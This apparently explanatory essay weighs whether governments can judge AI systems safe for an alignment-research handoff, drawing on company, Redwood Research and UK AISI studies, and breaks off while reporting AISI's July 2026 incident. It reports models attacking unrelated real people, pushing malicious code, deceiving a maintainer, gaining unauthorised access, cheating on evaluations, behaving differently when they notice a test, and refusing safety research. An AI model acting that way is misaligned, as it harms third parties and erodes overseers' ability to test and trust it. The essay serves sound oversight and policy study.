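# Can governments judge whether AI systems are safe to trust with alignment research?

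## What is the objection, and what decision is it about?

An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what its developers and users intend. Alignment research is the work of building aligned systems and checking whether a given system is aligned. A researcher might study how to train a model not to cheat on its tasks, how to read what goes on inside it, or how to notice when it misleads its supervisors. Few people do this work. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* estimates that about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic AI risks when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, its first GPT language model, and about six times as many by 2025. Most resources in AI still go towards making it more capable and cheaper.

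The companies that build frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) want AI systems to do more of this research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the main reason. AI systems may soon greatly speed up the building of stronger AI, and the work of making that AI safe will fall behind if it still depends on people, who are slow and scarce. Carlsmith therefore wants AI that can safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Carlsmith thinks such a system would be much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, and it could then help people build one.

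In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly in the hope that it will help solve alignment.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a real alignment problem. The researchers measured the gap between what the weak supervisor achieved alone and what the strong model achieved after training on correct answers. Two people working for about a week closed roughly 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of it, over 800 cumulative hours and for about $18,000 of computing. The result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring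 rules. Because they had set those rules in advance, they could tell whether the agents had succeeded, and a handoff begins when people can no longer tell.

### What a handoff would involve

A handoff is the decision to let AI systems do nearly all alignment research, and make the judgments in it, when people can no longer check most of the work. Carlsmith uses the word similarly, for the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. However good automation gets, it doesn't have to end in a handoff, because people could let an AI system run the whole research process while they evaluate its output and step in when they find a problem. They can choose whether to keep that arrangement, though keeping it may slow the research.

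*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a bigger step, which it calls "deferring" to AI systems. The systems would do virtually all the work of developing their successors, handle outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. In full deference, people rely on the systems for everything and could no longer contain them if they turned out to be badly misaligned. Both the reliance and the loss of control can be partial. A company might defer on some tasks and keep control of others, or leave strategy to people for a while.

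The plan is roughly for a company to defer to its AI systems soon after they can do the research and the strategy, because more capable systems would be harder to align and contain. The company first satisfies itself that the systems aren't scheming, meaning secretly working against their developers, and that they do good work on questions where nobody can easily check the answer. The systems then align the next generation, which aligns the one after. The hope is that systems that start out trustworthy enough will correct their own remaining faults and pass on fewer of them.

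Given a good start, Redwood Research tentatively puts the chance that the systems manage the risks above 90%, even with a lead of only a month or so over rivals and other outside dangers. This figure is a guess, and Redwood warns that deferring in a rush would pose huge risks and that buying more time would be much better. Humans would keep authority over long-run questions, because the systems would stay open to correction by some human group, such as part of the US government. So a government could have a role even under a plan for a rushed handoff, as the authority the AI systems answer to afterwards.

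There may be no single moment of decision. GovAI's September 2026 paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that Anthropic's AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic had already found that human review of code was becoming a bottleneck. A company in that position has a reason to reduce review one task at a time, and it could reach a handoff that nobody approved. A government, or anyone else who wants a say, would first have to define what counts as making the decision.

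### Who decides today, and who objects

At present, AI companies make this decision themselves. OpenAI writes that people there set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI itself chose to pause part of its training for two weeks and chose when to resume. Chatham House, the British foreign-affairs institute, says that outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI development, in largely unregulated conditions.

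Some of the objectors work at the AI companies. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. OpenAI says that whether and how to proceed must depend partly on informed democratic choices.

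In July 2026, a large group of AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The programmer Simon Willison reports a final count of 1,324 signatures, including those of Pachocki and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The request leaves open who would decide whether to use these tools to slow development.

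Outsiders object more sharply. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that humans don't have enough attention to monitor all the AI systems the companies hope to run, and that the public would try to stop the companies if it understood the plan. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, cites Anthropic's warning to investors, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". A handoff that goes badly would harm people beyond the company's shareholders, so the critics think the company's managers shouldn't be the only ones to approve it.

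### The objection in premises

The common reply to these critics runs as follows.

1. Before a handoff, someone has to judge whether the AI systems are safe to trust with alignment research.
2. Governments lack the technical skill to make that judgment (the competence claim).
3. Governments cannot reach that judgment before events overtake it (the speed claim).
4. Whoever judges worse, or more slowly, should not decide.
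5. So governments should not decide, and the company should.

People who make this argument usually leave premise 4 unstated. Given premise 4, either the competence claim or the speed claim is enough to rule governments out, so rebutting only one of them doesn't defeat the argument.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made the competence claim plainly. In a television interview covered by Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (2023), he said the companies should define the reasonable boundaries of AI because nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible. Futurism quotes him as adding, "There's no one in the government who could get it right." Fortune (2023) also reported that a month earlier he had predicted a "clumsy" official response because he thought very few people in government understood the technology. He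 made these remarks months before Britain founded its AI testing institute, so they can't settle whether the claim holds now.

Critics of the companies accept much of the same claim. Chatham House complains of an imbalance of power, writing that governments lack the computing resources, expertise and legal authority to evaluate companies' models independently, though it makes a partial exception for a few AI security institutes. A legislature can grant legal authority by passing a law, but expertise takes longer to acquire. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the imbalance in talent was huge and would take a long time to correct (openparliament.ca). He blamed the salaries that companies can pay, but still wanted governments to regulate those companies more seriously.

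The speed claim has more varied backers. Anthropic warns that AI systems able to build their own successors could arrive before most institutions are prepared, and that the world doesn't have the decades it took to build arms-control verification. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who co-wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive" and is particularly inflexible in adopting new technology. Ball also worries about governments acting too early, since a premature rule can lock in a mistake. By September 2026, a New York Times headline described governments "being left behind" as AI accelerates, which Parekh (2026) discusses in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*. Kornbluh agrees that democratic government is too slow, and concludes that it needs faster tools.

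Schmidt, Chatham House, Krueger and Ball were all discussing AI policy in general, so they only imply the objection as it applies to a handoff. Anthropic comes closest to discussing a handoff, but it does not draw the same conclusion. It wants people outside AI companies involved in the deliberation, and it says any credible pause would have to specify, among other things, who adjudicates it.

People usually claim only that governments lack the competence to make this judgment, but that favours leaving it to the company only if the company would judge better. The alignment researchers whom Transformer interviewed knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and of no consensus on what would be good enough. If nobody can make this judgment well, that might be a reason for everyone to wait, but it is no reason to leave the decision to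 the company. The argument also overlooks assessors independent of both the government and the company.

Premise 4 has some support. A poor judge can clear an unsafe system, and can also hold back a safe one while a less careful rival catches up, which is the danger Anthropic sees in badly coordinated slowdowns. A month-long review would use up a developer's entire one-month lead. But the premise is doubtful as a general rule, and Ball seems to reject it in the case of war. Ball told Wiblin that even if AI systems become far better military planners, people should still decide whether to enter a conflict through a political process. Ball also thinks government is best placed to address catastrophic risks. Someone can hold both views and still think officials are slow.

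### The view that states will step in regardless

Some writers think the argument starts from a false assumption about who is in charge. *AI Researchers Don't Understand the State* argues that people who work on AI treat its future as a competition between companies, with governments in the background. A company that meant to steer AI all the way to the end would have to prevent everybody else from building it irresponsibly. On this view, that amounts to gaining control of every government on Earth, which governments would have little reason to allow. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made a similar argument in March 2026 (quoted in Gruber 2026). He wrote that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the United States would have every incentive to destroy the company.

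Events in 2026 lend this some support. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that two of America's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days that month because of the US government. By September heads of state had issued a joint call for control of frontier models. Brakel (2026) responded to the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*.

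None of this is evidence that a state would judge well. The Commerce Department cited national security concerns without defining them. But if states are going to step in anyway, the claim that officials lack the competence to judge becomes an argument for informing them before they act rather than for keeping them out.

### Four roles for a government

"Deciding" covers several jobs, and a government could take on one of them without the rest.

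It could do the tests itself. The competence claim applies here in full, because testing takes skilled staff, computing power and access to the models. Speed matters somewhat less if official testers get early access and can work alongside the company's own. Three public bodies are the obvious candidates for at least part of this work:

- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute with £100 million over two years, tests frontier models.
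- The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), twice renamed since its start as the US AI Safety Institute, is the testing centre inside the Commerce Department.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

Setting the standard is a different job. It means deciding how much evidence a company must have before a handoff and how much risk is acceptable. How much evidence to require is a technical question, but how much risk to accept mainly isn't, and engineers have no special authority over how much danger the public should bear. A government can also write a standard long before anyone needs it, so slow deliberation does less harm. Ball's worry about lock-in is a stronger objection here than the claim about speed, because an early standard could easily measure the wrong thing while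 researchers still disagree about what "good enough" means.

The effect of a veto depends mostly on whether the company may go ahead before the government decides. If it must wait for approval, each week of official delay shortens its lead, and the speed claim is strongest. If it may go ahead unless the government says no, delay leaves the public unprotected instead of slowing the company. The government can rely on other people's tests, which weakens the competence claim, but officials who can't understand the results will either approve everything or block by guesswork.

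The least demanding job is to check that someone competent did the tests. Officials would ask whether the testers were independent of the company, whether they had enough access, and what the company did about their findings. Officials could approve testers in advance, so the speed claim is weak here. The competence claim still applies, though less strongly, because people who can't tell a good test from a bad one may also have trouble telling good testers from bad ones.

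The heads of the leading companies have proposed arrangements that mix these roles. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares them. Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers something like FINRA, the body through which the US securities industry regulates its own brokers under federal supervision. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes putting independent technical experts on the new body's board. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a US-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries, companies and safety standards.

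As Axios describes them, all three depend on a company releasing its models or seeking access to markets. A company needs to do neither to hand its alignment research over to a model. It could use a model that it never sells, and a check at release would come too late or not at all. GovAI's proposals fit this case better because they would put auditors inside companies, require companies to report whether and how AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions, and let governments shut down dangerous experiments while they are still running.

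## What would a government have to judge before trusting an AI with alignment research?

An auditor inside an AI company would still have to know what to look for. Redwood Research's account of deferring to AI systems implies four judgments:

1. whether the system is capable enough to do the research
2. whether it is pursuing hidden aims
3. whether it does good work on tasks where nobody can easily check the result
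4. whether it will keep the systems it builds aligned

A mistake about any one of these could make a handoff go badly, and the evidence gets thinner further down the list.

### Is the system capable enough?

Capability is the easiest of the four to test, because the tester usually knows what counts as success. Testers give the model a task, score the result and compare it with what skilled people achieve. They need a working copy of the model and enough computing power to run it many times. A version without safeguards also helps, because safeguards can make the model refuse tasks it is able to do.

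Outsiders can already do this well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model was still well below the company's researchers and engineers at AI research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran its own tests and got consistent results. In biology, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment that took less than three weeks. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October, including to a version with no biological safeguards, and had the final report four days before the model's release. SecureBio found that an early version rarely refused one set of dangerous requests, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them.

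These tests have limits. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* notes that models quickly reach top scores on even difficult benchmarks, that high scores often overstate real-world usefulness, and that experts disagree about what current systems can do. The tests also cover only part of the job. Redwood Research wants a system that can handle messy conceptual problems, anticipate safety issues and make strategic decisions with little feedback, and scores on programming tasks are weak evidence of those abilities.

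A government would want to establish both a lower and an upper limit on the systems' capabilities. Redwood Research, which wants to defer to AI systems early, puts the upper limit at roughly the level of top human experts, though the systems might work more than 30 times faster. The upper limit is harder to establish because a model that fails a task may not have tried. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, but it lists that possibility among the limitations of its case.

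### Is it pursuing hidden aims?

An alignment evaluation tests what a model tends to do, including when it has the chance to misbehave. Good behaviour in many tests doesn't establish what the model would do in an untested situation, and the situations that matter most in a handoff can't be staged safely. This is the main reason alignment evaluations lag behind capability evaluations. Anthropic's *Recommendations* calls the company's own measures of alignment "relatively surface-level" and says that many of the deeper questions are vague or ill-defined. It asks, without answering, what would make anyone comfortable widely deploying a model that could do extreme harm but generally behaves well in the laboratory.

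Independent researchers are also dissatisfied with the tools. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings. They recommend that benchmark designers map what can and can't be measured, and use better probabilistic measures of risk.

Companies therefore rely on several kinds of evidence at once. The *Risk Report* gives four reasons for thinking that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour and that the company has missed:

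- its experience with earlier models
- its experience with training processes that researchers designed to go wrong
- the details of how it trained these particular models
- the results of its alignment tests

Someone with only a working copy of the model could attempt the tests but little else. To assess the argument about training, a government would need the training records and people who can read them. The report also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. Checking that claim requires data on how the company uses its models internally.

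Records of what models did can be very informative, but the relevant ones are hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic noticed that the search had missed some transcripts only while assembling material for METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which the company didn't identify until August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

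A government with a legal right to those records would still need the means to search them. At that volume it would probably need AI reviewers too, and in this case the reviewer belonged to the same family as the models it reviewed. The September *System Card* raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents of this kind, which happened by accident during cybersecurity tests that were not designed to measure alignment. The company's assessment of the risk from automated AI research did not change.

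Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give a reason not to rely on a model's own answers when judging whether to trust it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 security incident* examines an AISI cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. The investigators ran the model in simulated versions of the situation. It frequently attacked even where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Mythos 5 may not have been concealing an aim in any deep sense, but its stated judgment was a poor guide to its actions.

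### What is a passed test worth?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. It matters because a government judging a model wants to know how it behaves when nobody is testing it. In a pre-release test by UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Ifeng, a Chinese news site, reported this figure in December 2026 from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

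The figure is easy to over-read, because a model can notice a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise, as Anthropic's written principles for Claude ask it to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure. Anthropic used tools that read parts of the model's internal processing to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped an actual choice. It found strong signs of this in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. If it made the model more careful, the audit results make the model look better than it is.

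AISI and Anthropic both studied the July incident, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have been more aware of being evaluated. A government would need to know which explanation is right before trusting an AI with alignment research.

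Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance before testing that a model is untrustworthy. A trustworthy model passes the test 95% of the time, and an untrustworthy one passes 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 760 of the 800 trustworthy ones and 60 of the 200 untrustworthy ones would pass. Since 60 of the 820 models that passed are untrustworthy, a pass lowers the chance that a model is untrustworthy from 20% to about 7%.

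Now suppose that untrustworthy models recognise the test and pass it 90% of the time. Of the 940 models that pass, 180 are untrustworthy, so a model that passes still has about a 19% chance of being untrustworthy. The judge has learned almost nothing from the test, although the certificate looks the same.

Extra tests help much less in the second case. With the same invented numbers, passing two independent tests of the first kind would lower the chance to about 2%, while passing ten of the second kind would lower it only to about 13%. Even 13% is too low, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next, so the ten results wouldn't be independent.

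A failed test is still informative. In the first case, a failure raises the chance that the model is untrustworthy from 20% to about 78%, and in the second, to about 33%. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model's reasoning suggests it thought the situation was a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for that belief, so the belief does little to excuse bad behaviour.

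Nobody knows whether a test catches 30% or 90% of faulty models. Researchers can estimate the share by deliberately training models with known faults and counting how many the test catches, but a planted fault may be easier to catch than one that arose by accident. The 20% starting estimate that a model is unsafe is also a guess, and a judge who starts from 2% will clear models that a judge who starts from 50% would hold back. Records of ordinary use help because they show how the model behaves outside formal tests, and tools that read its internal processing may reveal that it recognizes a test even when it never says so. Both require much more access than the ability to ask the model questions.

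### Does it do good work that nobody can easily check?

A system could have no hidden aims and still do poor research. Carlsmith describes two ways to evaluate research. A judge can examine the output, such as a paper or a proof, or the process that produced it. To assess whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone who can't follow the physics can still look into who wrote it and how. In practice, most evaluation combines the two approaches, and the less a judge can tell from the output, the more the process matters.

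Researchers often have good reason to think their human colleagues are honestly trying. Carlsmith thinks evidence of honest effort is harder to get for AI systems, which may learn to produce whatever earns a good rating. A government would therefore want to see what the company rewarded in training as well as the finished research.

How much this matters depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about empirical alignment research because science has a good record of evaluating experimental work. For example, others can reproduce the result of an experiment on whether a monitoring method catches planted errors. In conceptual research, people may have to judge whether an argument about the behaviour of much more capable systems is sound just by thinking about it, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak check. Carlsmith hopes to automate empirical research first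 and use it to improve the methods for evaluating conceptual research. UK AISI already funds or studies parts of this problem as open research, and in *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* it asks for ways to assess AI on tasks where expertise, cost or time limits human evaluation.

For now, the check on conceptual work is mostly expert opinion, and there is some evidence on how far experts agree. In *TASTE*, published in August, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) set out to measure whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research, so they first had to find out which proposals experienced researchers prefer.

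They began with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and AISI had written for a fellowship programme, derived 45 research questions from them, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 new proposals in response to those questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them rated each set, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

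Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that a researcher had discussed and felt strongly confident about. To get a usable benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and they limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experts agree with the preferred answer on 77% of them. A more common measure of agreement gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

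Claude Fable 5 scored highest, picking the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and none did clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The test used so few pairs that each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models doesn't mean much. The lack of clear progress is more interesting, because these models have improved enormously at work with checkable answers.

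Some results suggest that the gap could close. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Models did worse when both proposals answered the same question, partly because they gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it.

The results for the human experts matter more to the competence claim. The 77% overstates their performance, because Baig and colleagues had already excluded pairs on which a preference was weak or uncertain. The 53% may understate it, because one model wrote all the proposals, and those answering the same question may not have differed much in quality. The researchers also had little time. A commenter under the LessWrong post on *TASTE* calculated that they spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, which matches the paper's schedule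 of 150 minutes for 15 proposals. An official review of a handoff would presumably take longer.

More time wouldn't remove all of the disagreement, though. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and sorted the causes:

- Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on future systems, accounted for 23%.
- Different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success accounted for 21%.
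- One researcher misreading the proposal accounted for 17%.
- One researcher not knowing about earlier work accounted for 9%.
- Text that confused both researchers accounted for 6%, and uncertainty about whether a proposal answered its question for 5%.
- The remaining 19% had other causes.

Careful reading and better drafting would resolve many of the misunderstandings, but the two largest causes are disagreements between people who understood the proposal.

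Ten researchers can't represent the whole field, and assessing finished research with results is probably easier than picking a promising proposal. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains a much larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from submissions to a major conference. Its labels come from the conference reviewers' scores, so it also treats human opinion as the correct answer. In both cases, agreement among experts doesn't show that they are right, because they may share a blind spot. Still, *TASTE* is a reason to doubt that any small group of experts, wherever they work, could read an AI system's research plans and reliably identify the good ones.

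### Will it keep its successors aligned?

Finally, a government would have to make a forecast about AI systems that don't exist yet. Redwood Research uses the term "Basin of Good Deference" for the starting points that are good enough for each generation of AI systems to improve on the one before. It is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but says it's unclear how the basin works or how easy it is to get into. If there is no such basin, people could still rely on AI systems for other tasks, but not for making further reliance safe.

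Direct evidence is scarce. A company could let its AI researchers train a weaker model and have people inspect the result, which is roughly what Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors did on a small scale. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* warns that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, so good results from one generation of models are only modest evidence about the next.

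A government could base its judgment partly on how much effort the company sets aside for safety. Redwood Research thinks the safety work needed to keep each generation of AI systems trustworthy could take negligible effort, or ten times as much as making the systems more capable. It expresses this effort as lead time, and gives three months as an example of what a developer might need. The AI systems may be no better than people at estimating the effort required, and could devote far too little to safety. To check, a government would need to see the plans for the next model, the division of computing power between safety and capability work, and the experiments behind both.

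### Which of these difficulties are peculiar to governments?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes two reasons AI systems can be hard to oversee, which call for different remedies. One is that somebody is keeping a secret. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a fairly simple statistical model protected by a trade-secret claim, and an order to disclose it would let a competent reviewer assess it. The other is that some frontier models can recognise an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, a problem that full access to their internals and training logs doesn't solve. Rost offers the pattern as a hypothesis, having compared only six cases and rated them alone.

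Lack of access is a difficulty of the first kind, and governments share it with every other outsider. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the internal report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It didn't use the veto, and they expect different terms in future. METR can only negotiate for better access, such as places for evaluators inside the company, whereas a legislature can require it. On this point, a government is potentially better placed than other outside judges.

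Staffing is a problem for governments in particular, because of the pay gap Krueger described. An official who can't interpret training records or notice that a test is too easy may not know what to ask for. This part of the competence claim is sound. It matters most for capability tests and the company's records, where skilled people can often find the answer. A government can hire outside experts to provide some of that skill.

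Nobody has the answer to much of the rest. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, write for AISI that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. A company's researchers know far more than officials do about how they built a model, which gives them a real advantage in looking for hidden aims, but they face the same uncertainty about how much to trust a passed test and what the next generation will be like. The *TASTE* study recruited its ten raters from a fellowship programme and an independent research centre, and none came from a company's own safety team. A government could hire people like them, who would probably disagree with each other about as much as the raters did.

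## How well has the UK's AI Security Institute judged frontier AI systems?

The UK's AI Security Institute is the best evidence against the claim that governments lack the competence to judge AI systems. This government body has tested frontier models since November 2023 and sometimes finds faults that their developers missed. It has also made a serious mistake, and in September 2026 it temporarily lost early access to the newest American models.

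### Staff, money and powers

AISI's research team grew quickly. In June 2023 the department it now belongs to employed one AI researcher, as AISI's chair recalled about a year later. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* reports two dozen researchers by early 2024, with more than 165 years of combined experience, and by May there were over 30. Some of the leaders came from Google DeepMind and Oxford. The team was large for the small field of AI safety, though its researchers also covered other subjects.

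Bloomberg has described AISI as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models (cited in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). It still pays less than the private sector, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has been good at bringing top technical people into government (2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Krueger was right that salaries are a handicap, but Britain assembled a capable team within a year anyway.

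AISI has no statutory powers and cannot veto a model's release. Its pre-release testing rests on the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where, according to AISI, companies agreed that governments should test their models before release. A company can stop cooperating at any time, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation would change that. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help companies develop technical standards and says it does not want to mandate requirements.

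Ministers also decide what AISI works on. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* included both safety and security in the institute's scope. In February 2025 the institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri now describe its remit as that of a security research body and say that widening it would take a conscious political decision. One can reasonably object that AISI isn't a dependable judge if its remit shifts with political priorities.

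The change doesn't seem to have set back alignment research much. AISI published its main alignment evaluations after it was renamed, and by February 2026 its Alignment Project had £27 million in total funding and a first group of 60 research projects. But a later government could cut the work this one expanded just as easily.

### What AISI has found about capabilities

Most of AISI's published testing measures what models can do. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems.

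In one set of tests, AISI measured models' knowledge of biology and chemistry using two private collections of over 280 open-ended questions each, and compared the models with people who had PhDs or similar professional experience. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models passed the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best result was about 60% higher than the experts' score, which works out at roughly 61%.

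Another study tested whether models help people with no scientific training write a protocol for a laboratory procedure. Some participants used frontier models, while others had only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Separately, AISI scored model-written protocols on a ten-point scale and tested a selection of them in a laboratory to check the scores.

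In cybersecurity, the models completed about half of AISI's apprentice-level tasks in 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. That year AISI also tested the first model that could complete tasks typically requiring over ten years of human experience. Success rates on tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself elsewhere rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models could sometimes underperform on purpose when AISI told them to, but AISI had no evidence at that point that they did so spontaneously.

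The clearest examples of AISI finding things that developers missed come from its tests of models' safeguards against misuse. It found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The companies had built and presumably tested these safeguards themselves, so they had either missed the weaknesses or left them in place. However, one model's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort to defeat as those of another model released six months earlier. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards.

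Some of AISI's later work makes its earlier scores look less reliable. In mid-2026 AISI reported that standard tests limit how much computing power an AI agent may use, and that raising the limit changes how capable the model appears. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The *Trends Report* had already warned that AISI may generally underestimate the most that models can do. These weaknesses matter if a government wants to establish an upper limit on a system's abilities before a handoff, though AISI deserves credit for finding and publishing them.

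The biology results also show that grading may become harder, because the models now know more than the experts AISI compared them with. This matters little when the right answer is already established or a laboratory can check it, since the grader then doesn't need to know more than the model. It matters more for open-ended work. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that AI models grade many of the answers, using marking guides written by human experts, and that AISI calibrates these graders against human scores. That method will become less reliable as the gap grows between what the models know and what the people writing the guides know. Company researchers face the same problem, so it isn't a reason to prefer their judgement to AISI's.

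### Would models sabotage safety research?

A capable model might do alignment research badly on purpose. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed case of sabotage. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in safety research.

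Refusal is much better than sabotage because people can see it and respond. But a company can't hand its alignment research to a system that keeps refusing to do it, so the result is still useful to anyone judging a handoff.

The absence of sabotage is harder to interpret. If a tester sees no sabotage in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing none is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, and a system that did 100,000 research tasks would sabotage about 1,000 of them. These numbers are hypothetical, and they make the test look more informative than it is because they assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. AISI's result is evidence of good behaviour, but much weaker evidence than a handoff would need.

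The study also tested old models. Opus 4.5 dates from late 2025, and Anthropic has replaced it several times since. A government couldn't approve handing alignment research to a 2026 system based on this study, but it could run the same kind of test again.

### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The people running the test soon found that an AI agent had been acting against real people on the live internet, as AISI's *Incident Report* describes.

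AISI tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge, in 122 runs, to compare two simulated computer networks. In ten of those runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the challenge. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

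Judging by the counts, Mythos 5 did something of this kind in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol did in one of 35. The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used what an earlier agent had left behind.

Several of AISI's own choices contributed:

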